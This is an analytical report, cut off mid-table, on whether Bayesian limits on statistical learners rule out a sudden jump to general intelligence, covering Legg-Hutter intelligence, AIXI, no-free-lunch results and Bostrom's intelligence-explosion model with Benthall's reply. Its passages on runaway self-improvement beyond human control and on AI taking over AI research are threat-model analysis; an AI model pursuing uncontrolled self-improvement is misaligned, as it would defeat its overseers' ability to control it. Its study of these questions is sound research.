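# Does statistical learning rule out a sudden jump to universal intelligence? The Bayesian argument and the case for a missing component

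## The claim and the terms it depends on

Statistical learning means fitting a model to data so that it predicts new cases. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is its most successful form and underlies the language models, image recognizers and game-playing programs of the past decade. These systems have come to handle a wider range of tasks as developers gave them more data and computing power. Some researchers think present systems lack one ingredient, and that adding it would suddenly turn narrow competence into broad competence. Others think the way statistical learning works rules out such a leap.

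The argument against a sudden jump is that a system that learns from data gets better at predicting only if it starts from better assumptions, sees better data or computes more. Each of these is a matter of degree, and people improve them a little at a time. Connecting several such systems produces a larger system of the same kind, with no access to anything its parts lacked. So no such system should suddenly become able to do everything.

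There is no canonical statement of this argument. Its pieces come from Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, who used a Bayesian model of a predicting agent to answer warnings about runaway AI, from essays on uncertainty by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, and from a long debate among forecasters about sudden technological progress. Put together, they run:

1. What a statistical learner predicts comes from its prior assumptions, its data and its computation.
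2. Each of these improves by degrees.
3. Joining such learners together adds no new source of knowledge.
4. Therefore no system built from them will suddenly acquire universal competence.

Theorists largely accept the first premise, though they dispute how narrow a learner's starting assumptions have to be. The rest of this report mostly examines the second and third premises and the inference from them to the conclusion. The inference looks most open to challenge, because a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, as when steadily heated water starts to boil at a particular temperature.

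### Statistical learning and Bayes' rule

Rothschild (2026) writes in *The New Associationism* that machine learning has no precise definition, but that its core is finding and exploiting statistical patterns in a substantial pool of data. A word processor that changes the font when a user picks a new one does not learn statistically, because a programmer fixed the response in advance. In the standard example of statistical learning, a network receives images that people have labeled "cat" or "non-cat." It guesses, and the training procedure scores the guess against the label and adjusts the network's internal parameters to reduce the error. Rothschild argues that language models and game-playing programs also rely on this gradual, error-driven process, but as one component of a larger architecture. A system "built from statistical learning" may therefore also contain parts that nobody trained,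 such as the look-ahead search in a chess program.

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner would use data. It gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ once the data $D$ are in:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the data. $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true, and $P(D)$ is the probability of the data across all hypotheses. The result, $P(H \mid D)$, is the posterior.

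Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about a coin. Either it is fair, with a prior of 90 percent, or it lands heads 80 percent of the time, with a prior of 10 percent. Five tosses come up heads. A fair coin does that about 3.1 percent of the time and the biased coin about 32.8 percent, so the data are roughly 10.5 times more probable under the biased hypothesis. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, raises the probability of the biased hypothesis from 10 percent to about 54 percent, and the learner's forecast of heads on the next toss rises from 53 percent to 66 percent. The prior also limits what the learner can conclude. If the coin actually has two heads, a possibility to which the prior gave no probability, the forecast will never rise above 80 percent, however many tosses the learner sees.

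Nobody writes out a list of hypotheses for a neural network, so it may seem odd to speak of its prior. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the idea carries over. A large network can represent a vast range of functions, but its design makes some of them far likelier outcomes of training than others, and this preference does the work of a prior. Wilson uses a decades-old bound to make the point exact. For errors measured between 0 and 1, and $n$ independent examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

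$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $P(h)$ is the prior probability of the hypothesis $h$ that training arrived at. Take a hypothesis with a prior of one in $2^{100}$ and 10,000 examples. At 95 percent confidence, the true error exceeds the training error by at most 6 percentage points. Four times as much data brings that down to 3 points. The first two premises are both visible in the formula: prior and data set the limit, and the limit moves smoothly as they improve. But it is a ceiling on average error. Performance on a particular task can still change abruptly underneath it.

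The third premise, about joining learners, is harder to defend as it stands. In classical information theory, no fixed calculation on a set of data can add information to it, so a second network that only processes the output of a first would have nothing new to draw on. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that this result assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper defines "epiplexity" as the structure that a computationally limited observer can learn from data, leaving out whatever is random or looks random to that observer, and argues that computation can create information in this sense. Chess makes the idea plausible. The rules already determine the best move in every position, yet someone who has also studied thousands of computer-generated games plays much better than someone who knows only the rules. Joining learners adds no new observations of the world,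 but it could still add something a real system can use, and the case against a jump depends on the claim that it doesn't.

### Universal and general intelligence

Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every computable environment, meaning any environment whose behavior a program could generate. General intelligence is a weaker notion, human-like breadth of ability. People often switch between the two, but the argument's conclusion is quite different depending on which they mean.

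The standard measure of universal intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They imagine an agent that acts, observes the result and receives a reward, over and over. Its score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations.

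The measure favors breadth over excellence in one field. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, and picks the best action 90 percent of the time. They were unsure how humans would score, and suggested that people might not be so far above some learning algorithms.

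AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each one by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it requires the exact value of $K$, which no program can compute in general. Finding the shortest program for something means ruling out all the shorter candidates, but some of them run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter add that even if $K$ were known, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice.

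A more basic obstacle is that every predictor a computer can run fails on some computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam identified this problem in 1963, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves it in a few lines. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, one can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs a digit to which the first gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program never learns to predict it.

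Read literally, the conclusion that no learner will jump to universal intelligence is true, but the reason has little to do with learning. The conclusion also holds for hand-written programs, and at any speed of progress. The proof does not limit how large a step a system might take toward the ideal. The open question is whether a system could jump to *general* intelligence, and answering it requires some agreement on what general intelligence is.

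In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his reason: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence." Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some extent. But he held that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation, and that with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. The universality threshold is the point at which a system gains this ability.

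LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that humans are not general in either sense. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with an ordinary chess program, and people call him good only because they judge him against other people. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which Goldfeder and colleagues doubt, humans have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems."

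Goldfeder and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least about sudden progress. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and it can run any learning algorithm given enough time and memory, but that does not make it competent at anything. The Bayesian argument concerns what a system learns with the resources it has, not what it could learn with unlimited resources. Hassabis is still right that a system can fall short of universality without being narrow.

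Sterkenburg calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every algorithm carries assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others, a result known as "no free lunch." Wilson replies that the best-known theorems of this kind average over all possible datasets, most of which have no pattern, whereas real data tend to have simple structure, which neural networks also tend to favor. For example, a language model trained only to complete text can make competitive forecasts of numerical time series. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that good generalization requires something close to a universal prior. As partial evidence, it cites a network that learned to approximate ideal universal prediction after training only on the output of randomly generated programs. It is still unknown whether ordinary networks favor all short programs in this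 way. If they do, a learner's prior limits it less than the coin example suggests.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, with no principled way to combine them into one scale or set a threshold. By contrast, Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes four scholars there who concluded that current language models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by reasonable standards. Because experts disagree this much, asking whether "general intelligence" will arrive suddenly is not very informative unless one names a measure and asks whether it will jump.

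### What counts as a jump

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If a test score has been rising 10 points a year and one new system adds 50, the discontinuity is five years. Computer chess had a discontinuity of about that size in 2007. Two people can measure the same event differently because deciding how to extend the old trend takes judgment.

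AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero, because they make any first instance look like a jump. The first scooter of a given brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress. The first AGI would be a jump in the same trivial sense. AI Impacts argues that a new trait important enough to transform the economy should also affect something people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is a reasonable test for any prediction of a leap in generality.

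Measuring in years leaves out how much effort went into each year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety approach, measures against inputs instead. It relies on an assumption called "approximate continuity", which is that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption doesn't extend to calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, the amount of research done in a year might multiply, and capabilities might rise sharply within months. That would still count as continuous, because the inputs would have risen sharply too.

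They also allow for some surprises. A sudden gain is compatible with approximate continuity if it is

- not too large, so that a model does not go from incapable to reliable at a task in one step;
- not too frequent, so that developers can afford to deal with each one;
- not too general, so that it stays within a narrow skill and weaknesses elsewhere limit its effect.

The two measures can give different results. A company that used five years' worth of growth in computing power for a single training run might produce a five-year jump by AI Impacts' measure and none by DeepMind's. DeepMind's version fits the Bayesian argument better, because developers supply the prior, data and computation, and Bayes' rule doesn't govern how fast they do so. But research effort is hard to count, and someone counting loosely enough could attribute almost any breakthrough to the effort that came before it.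 Approximate continuity is therefore testable only where someone has measured the inputs independently, and even where it holds, it does not rule out rapid progress.

### Two Bayesian arguments, and two claims about a missing component

Two different arguments in this debate use Bayes' rule. In the argument about the learner, the hypotheses concern whatever the AI system is trying to predict, the prior is part of the system's design, and the conclusion is about what the system can do. In the argument about the forecaster, a person compares the hypotheses that AI will make a sudden jump and that it will stay on trend. The prior is based on how often other technologies have jumped (the base rate), and the conclusion is the probability of a jump. AI Impacts uses this second argument, as do Shah and colleagues for part of their case.

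Neither argument can replace the other. A forecaster can reject all three premises of the argument about the learner and still think a jump unlikely because jumps are rare. That rarity is not evidence of a mechanism that prevents jumps, or of anything else about how learning works. But a convincing proof that learners cannot jump would be strong evidence for the forecaster.

The opposing view also contains two claims that people tend to treat as one. The first is that present systems lack a component they need to be general, as the physicist David Deutsch and others maintain, and the second is that finding this component will cause a jump. LeCun, for example, holds the first without the second. He thinks language models alone will never reach human-level ability and that the field needs more fundamental research, and he calls predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional."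 A newly found component might work poorly at first, or need years of data and tuning before it beat existing systems.

Some people expect a jump even if no component is missing. AI Impacts considers the idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm and notes that researchers may already have it, in which case the main remaining task would be gathering enough hardware to run it. If the algorithm is still undiscovered, a jump on discovery is more plausible, but AI Impacts points out that society has invented many simple things and few of them produced a discontinuity. Shah and colleagues are slightly more open to a jump. They think a radically different training technique would probably follow its own smooth scaling curve. That curve could begin well above the old one, though they consider this unlikely.

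## What Bayesian theory says about the limits of a learner

Benthall was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that improves itself faster and faster until nobody can control it. Benthall's reply is the closest thing in print to the Bayesian argument against a jump. But it concerns a machine that modifies itself, so some of its steps don't apply when people add a component to a machine.

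### Growth and recalcitrance

Bostrom's model of growth, as Benthall sets it out, is a single equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence. $O$ is "optimization power," the effort that goes into improving the system. $R$ is recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how strongly the system resists further improvement. Some of the effort comes from outside, for instance from a team of researchers, and some from the system itself, which can contribute more as it becomes more capable. Benthall writes this as $O = \alpha I + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the outside help and $\alpha I$ the system's own contribution. If recalcitrance stays at a constant $k$, then

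$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}$$

and intelligence grows exponentially. This is the "intelligence explosion."

Benthall objects that recalcitrance may rise as well. A system that has already made the easy improvements has to search longer for the next one. If recalcitrance rises in a straight line with intelligence, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

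Once $I$ is large, the constants hardly matter and the rate of growth settles at $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$, so intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

Growth can depend heavily on whether recalcitrance rises with $I$. In an invented example, two systems start at $I = 1$, and in both the effort is $I + 1$. The first has a constant recalcitrance of 10. The second has a recalcitrance of $I + 9$, which also starts at 10. Both begin by gaining 0.2 units a year, but after 50 years the first has reached about 296 and the second about 29.

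Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and there are also cases in between. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, growth is roughly quadratic, which is slower than an explosion but much faster than linear growth. When Benthall posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI risk, one commenter pointed out that the argument needs recalcitrance to rise at least linearly in the range that matters, and that the paper gives little support for this.

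Another problem, which Benthall notes, is that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence. Without units, the contrast between linear and exponential growth has no fixed meaning. In chess, for example, a 400-point rating lead means odds of about ten to one. A player who gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds against a fixed opponent.

Both versions of the equation give smooth curves, without a jump, because Benthall and Bostrom chose smooth functions for effort and recalcitrance. A missing component would appear in the model as a sudden drop in $R$. Ruling that out requires an argument about what $R$ consists of, and Benthall tries to give one in his account of prediction.

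### Four ways to predict better

Benthall conjectures that getting better at anything partly means predicting it better. Hacking involves predicting computer networks, for example, and manipulating people involves predicting people. If prediction is very hard for an agent to improve by changing itself, so is intelligence. Benthall treats prediction as Bayesian updating, lists four factors that determine how well an agent does it, and asks how far the agent could improve each one through self-modification.

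| Factor | Meaning | Best possible | Recalcitrance to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How closely the calculation follows Bayes' rule | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | How quickly the system gets an answer | The limit of its hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | How much probability the true process has in advance | The true prior | Infinite, since the agent cannot alter it |
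| Data | How informative the observations are | No bound | Unknown |

An agent has no intelligent way to change its prior, almost by definition, because the prior is whatever bias it did not learn from data. It can't get more data just by thinking; it has to interact with the world. More data may not even help, since a correct update on a biased sample can make predictions worse. Benthall concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on its surroundings. If these become harder to find as the system improves, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) rises and the intelligence explosion dies out. Benthall concedes that this is "not a decisive argument" against an explosion.

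The commenters on LessWrong mostly objected to drawing a conclusion about the speed of self-improvement from the existence of a limit. One wrote that Benthall had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which few people dispute, not that it would stop near human ability. Another accepted that recalcitrance must eventually rise, but observed that mold in a refrigerator and a nuclear explosion both look exponential at first and then level off, at different scales.

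This reply seems right for accuracy and speed. No existing system performs exact Bayesian updates over a realistic range of hypotheses, and nobody knows how much accuracy the approximations lose. A single idea can also greatly increase speed on fixed hardware. The obvious way to break a signal of a million samples into its component frequencies takes about a trillion steps, while the fast Fourier transform gives the same answer in about 20 million. That one algorithm brought programmers some 50,000 times closer to the hardware limit without changing the limit itself. The second premise of the Bayesian argument requires a factor to improve gradually, and a limit on the factor does not show that it does.

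An agent may be unable to improve its own prior, but its designers can. They may know something about the problem, or they may try a thousand designs and keep the one that works. A missing component could be a better prior, and Benthall's model doesn't limit how much designers could improve the prior in one step. Priors can also come from earlier learning, because the posterior from one body of data serves as the prior for the next. Benthall contrasts using data intelligently with being "accidentally gifted" with correct beliefs, and a commenter replied that acquiring good priors through experience is a large part of becoming capable.

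The same commenter agreed that strictly limiting an AI's access to data would probably slow an explosion. But the commenter argued that an AI with access to the internet could process only a small fraction of it in any reasonable time, and so would almost certainly have plenty of unused data. Developers have since trained language models on a large part of the public web, so less of it is unused now. But a system can read data without learning everything in it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that what a learner with limited computation gets from data depends on the order of the examples and how they have been transformed, neither of which would matter to an ideal observer. The paper also describes ways to estimate the learnable structure in a dataset, and finds changes to training data that help models handle unfamiliar kinds of input. A new method of selecting or reworking old data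 could therefore improve a system without new observations.

The commenter's most basic complaint was that reasoning is more than repeated use of Bayes' theorem. Otherwise, people would differ only in how fast they think and how much they have seen. The hard part is estimating $P(D \mid H)$ when data and memory are scarce. This takes simple but accurate models of the world and good methods for combining them.

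Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* makes part of this worry precise. It studies learners that a computer could run and that try to predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. If one of these learners can master a family of patterns, so can some Bayesian learner of the same type, so Benthall loses little by treating the predictor as Bayesian. But while an ideal Bayesian that gives every possibility some prior probability becomes arbitrarily confident in the truth, a powerful Bayesian learner that runs on a computer generally does not, however much data it sees. Its prior also generally can't include all the relevant background knowledge. Results about ideal Bayesians therefore need checking before anyone applies them to machines.

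### Accumulating uncertainty and perpetual motion

Neil Lawrence's objection to Bostrom is more about the world than the learner. According to Sotala's summary of the 2016 version in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond some point because the world is too unpredictable. Possible futures multiply, so looking further ahead takes exponentially more resources, and small errors in the starting data grow with time.

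Weather forecasting is the standard case. Suppose errors double every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements would then extend the useful forecast by two days. To extend it by 20 days, a machine would have to measure the atmosphere about 1,000 times more precisely than forecasters do now.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. One piece of evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose best participants became known as superforecasters. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, so Sotala infers that they probably didn't weigh vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala also cites a professor who anticipated much of how Poland's economy would respond to the change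 from socialism to a market economy, using a model with three variables: inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less skilled experts could name only two variables and built no model.

These examples undercut the claim that better prediction always needs exponentially more resources. If chaos had limited the ordinary forecasters, nobody could have tripled their range by thinking more carefully about much the same news, so the ordinary forecasters must have been using their information poorly. Sotala also points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorological theory made it reliable. But the superforecasters showed no ability to foresee shocks such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, though they could predict some of the consequences. The evidence shows that it is possible to forecast better than ordinary humans do, but it doesn't establish how much better.

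Lawrence has since looked for a physical law that would rule out a superintelligence singularity. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) compares companies now promising such a singularity with imagined carmakers in 1925 promising a car that needs no fuel, which thermodynamics rules out. Lawrence starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing information always releases a minimum amount of heat.

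The work has not yet produced such a law, as Lawrence admits. Its mathematics so far describes an abstract system that exchanges no information with anything outside, which is an odd model for a learner, since learners depend on outside information. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (January 2026), Lawrence discusses Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of an intellect that could predict everything, which would need the laws of nature, complete data and enough computation. Wolfram's notion of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to run them. Lawrence asks whether proving something like this for the laws, the data or the computation would show that such an intellect is impossible, and answers, "I don't know." In *Information and Intelligence*, a talk from October 2026, Lawrence still poses the comparison with perpetual motion as a question.

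Even a successful theorem might not do much to rule out a sudden jump. The talk gives Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit at room temperature as about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. At that minimum, 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, would be enough to erase about 7 billion trillion bits every second. Thermodynamics forbids a car that runs without fuel, but it allows a new engine that goes much further on the same tank. The analogy therefore rules out improvement from nothing, but not a better engine, which is what the missing component is supposed to be.

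### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems look like the impossibility results that Lawrence is looking for. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible strategies. Every strategy makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every strategy is therefore wrong half the time, including the sensible one of expecting more of the same and the perverse one of expecting the opposite.

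The averaging treats all eight histories as equally probable, so after two tasty breakfasts, a third tasty one is as likely as a bad one. The same holds after any other beginning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if simple patterns are more probable than complicated ones, the result no longer holds and some algorithms do better than others on average.

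The theorems still support the claim that every algorithm carries assumptions, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that in many standard algorithms these assumptions are not fixed. Such algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that someone has chosen, and we can reasonably ask only that they do as well as possible with that model. Adding a component to a learning system may change the model without changing the algorithm. The theorems do not limit how much such a change can help on the problems people actually face.

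### What a better prior is worth

Bayesian theory quantifies the value of a better prior. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is an ideal predictor that considers every program that could be generating its data. It gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of about $2^{-n}$, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, uses this method to predict its environment.

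*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sets out why such averages predict well. Let $\nu$ range over the hypotheses, with prior weights $w_\nu$. The mixture gives a sequence of data $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

Suppose that one of the hypotheses, $\mu$, is true. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for $\mu$:

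$$\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_2 \frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The left side of the second inequality is the learner's total excess loss, which is how much more it loses than a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. A forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what then happened loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the loss is one bit for a forecast of 50 percent and zero for a correct forecast made with certainty. Over any length of time, the learner's total excess loss is at most the logarithm of one over the truth's prior weight.

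In the earlier coin example, the biased hypothesis had a prior of 10 percent. If it is true, the learner's total excess loss never exceeds 3.3 bits. The two-headed coin had a prior of zero, so the bound is infinite. If the coin is two-headed, the learner loses at least 0.32 bits on every toss, because its forecast of heads can never rise above 80 percent.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives the bound for Solomonoff induction, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true distribution. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the ideal predictor makes at most about $1.4n$ errors in total on any sequence that an $n$-bit program can generate.

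Suppose that describing the truth about some environment takes 1,000 bits with a learner's existing building blocks. A new component, perhaps a built-in notion of objects or of cause and effect, shortens the description to 100 bits, so the limit on the learner's excess loss also falls to 100 bits. If the component shortens no other description by more than 900 bits, it multiplies the probability of any data by at most $2^{900}$. Over the learner's entire lifetime, it can therefore save at most 900 bits of loss, about the size of a short sentence stored as text.

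This is the best formal support for the Bayesian argument. For a learner that already considers every hypothesis, a component is worth at most the number of bits by which it shortens a description. Missing 900 bits cannot permanently separate a narrow system from a general one, because the narrow system will eventually get those bits from data.

Whether 900 bits is a lot depends on how long each observation takes. If each one answers a single yes-or-no question, the component saves roughly 900 observations. A video camera provides that much in a fraction of a second, but a laboratory that runs one experiment a week would need 17 years. The bound also assumes that the learner sees the right answer after every guess. Someone trying to open a lock with a 40-bit code learns only that the last attempt failed, and would need about 550 billion attempts on average, compared with one for someone who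 knows the code. So a few bits can greatly help an agent that has to act, even if they would barely change its average score as a predictor.

The larger difficulty is that no real learner considers every possible hypothesis. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, for the same reason that AIXI can't be built. Its remaining uncertainty about the next digit can also shrink more slowly than any computable function, so nobody could calculate in advance when it will have settled on the truth. A real system searches a limited set of hypotheses with limited computation. If the truth lies outside that set, or if the search would never reach it, the system faces an endless loss, like the learner with the two-headed coin. A component that lets the system find the truth replaces that endless loss with a finite one, and the 900-bit calculation doesn't apply.

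*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that for any level of complexity, some predictor can learn every sequence up to that level. Such a predictor need not be much more complex than the sequences, but it cannot be much simpler, even with unlimited data and computing time. A few lines of code therefore cannot learn everything. This is a weaker objection to the idea of a missing component, because the rest of the system can supply the complexity. A large neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, and the new component could be tiny by comparison.

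### One prior for many problems

Wilson replies to the no-free-lunch theorems that real data have simple structure and neural networks favor it. His reply draws on earlier work with three colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). They prove that learning fails on incompressible data, meaning data that can't be produced by a program much shorter than the data itself. Real datasets on any subject are usually very compressible, so Wilson and his colleagues argue that a single prior favoring simple explanations can work for many real problems.

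One experiment tested whether ordinary networks have this preference, using tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each row was turned into a small image with one pixel per column, and a network designed for photographs was trained on the images. Such networks are designed on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related, which is false of these images. The network still learned to classify new cases well, and a bound based only on the simplicity of its solution accounted for most of its performance.

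Another experiment used number sequences generated from short arithmetic formulas. For example, $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and the effect was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random settings, favored simple repetitive strings. In *How do we build a general intelligence?*, Wilson (2024) asked whether the no-free-lunch theorems rule out AGI and concluded that universal learning should be possible in the real world.

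The experiments show that a preference for simplicity is common and useful, but they don't show that networks come close to Solomonoff's prior. The formulas used only three arithmetic operations and could not express most programs. Two learners can also share a preference for simple explanations yet disagree by hundreds of bits about how simple a particular explanation is.

If Goldblum and colleagues are right, the Bayesian argument can't rest on the claim that a learner's prior confines it to one domain, because a network designed for photographs also does well on airline-delay data. But anyone who thinks the missing component is a better prior then has to explain what it would add, if ordinary networks already have a good one. More data and computation might be enough to make such a network general, without any new discovery.

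### What averaging and composing modules can add

The third premise of the Bayesian argument was that joining learners adds no new source of knowledge. Whether this is true depends on how one joins them.

Suppose a system averages the predictions of several modules and shifts weight toward those that have predicted well. This is the mixture described earlier, with modules as the hypotheses. The probability it assigns to the data is a weighted average of the modules' probabilities, so it is at most the best module's probability and at least that probability times the module's weight. With 1,000 equally weighted modules, the system's total loss over its lifetime is at most 10 bits higher than the best module's. Bayesian averaging therefore protects the system against choosing the wrong module, but it doesn't create an ability that none of the modules had.

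A practical example from Goldblum and colleagues fits this pattern, though their method of averaging was different. They combined GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network that does well on small datasets and poorly on large ones, with ViT-B/16, a larger network that does the opposite. They blended the two outputs and added a penalty for relying on the larger network, so that it gained influence only where the data justified it. On both small and large datasets, the combination performed well, about matching whichever network was better.

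Composing modules, so that the output of one becomes the input of another, can enlarge the set of things a system is able to learn. For example, a speech recognizer turns sound into text, and a calculator turns written sums into answers. Averaging them makes no sense, but connecting them gives a system that answers spoken sums. Neither module could have learned to do this alone, even with more data, because the function was not among its hypotheses.

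It can also make them much easier to learn. Ten modules can form 100,000 different chains of five, if each module may appear more than once. Picking one of these chains takes about 17 bits, so if the right chain is among them, a Bayesian learner loses at most 17 bits in finding it. Learning the same function from raw sound might take thousands of bits or many more. Choosing among many designs also requires few examples. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test cases, and the winner's true error would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. The main difficulty would be the amount of computation needed to run all those models.

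So the third premise is true of observations and of Bayesian averaging, but false of composition. Even so, a chain of modules can compute only functions that can be built from those modules, and most chains are useless. If no module recognizes speech, rearranging the others will not produce one that does. Composition applies existing competence to new combinations of tasks, which may or may not amount to generality.

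Some additions go further and change what a system can compute. Goldblum and colleagues note that a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a bounded amount of computation on each input. It therefore cannot implement the many short programs that need more steps for harder inputs, even though these programs would generalize well and a simplicity prior would favor them. Goldblum and colleagues suggest giving such networks adjustable computing time and an external memory. With the right kind of control, these additions could in principle let a system compute anything computable. A modest engineering change would then make a very large class of hypotheses available at once. The system would still have to find the useful ones, and the mixture bound does not account for the computation that search requires.

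## Mathematical models in which steady learning gives sudden gains

A learner's ability may improve suddenly even if its assumptions, data and computation all improve gradually. Bayes' rule itself can turn a steady supply of evidence into an abrupt improvement.

### A Bayesian learner that suddenly catches on

Suppose a learner is watching a string of zeros and ones. It gives nearly all its prior to the hypothesis that the digits are random, and one part in $2^{100}$ to a rule that predicts every digit. The rule is true. Each new digit is then twice as probable under the rule as under randomness, which amounts to one bit of evidence, so the odds on the rule double every time. After $n$ digits they are

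$$\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid D)}{P(\text{random} \mid D)} \approx 2^{\,n-100}$$

After 90 digits, the rule has a probability of only about 0.1 percent, and the learner's forecasts are little better than coin tosses. The probability then rises from 1 percent just after the 93rd digit to 99 percent just before the 107th, a span of about 13 digits.

This is consistent with the bound on a Bayesian mixture's total loss, which here is 100 bits. The learner loses about one bit per digit for most of the first hundred digits and then almost nothing. The bound limits how long poor performance can last, but it doesn't make the improvement gradual. With a prior of one in $2^{1000}$, the improvement would come after ten times as many digits but would still take only about 13 digits.

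The sudden gain in this example depends on half-right theories being useless. Suppose instead that the rule has ten independent parts, each with a prior of one in $2^{10}$ and each governing every tenth digit. The whole rule has the same prior as before, but the probability of each part now climbs from 1 percent to 99 percent between roughly the 34th digit and the 166th, and the forecasts improve throughout. A real learner would also have to find the rule, whereas this one had it among its hypotheses from the start.

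### Chains of steps

The success rate on a task with many steps can rise suddenly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and one failure ruins the task, a task of $k$ steps succeeds with probability $p^k$.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Average of the three |
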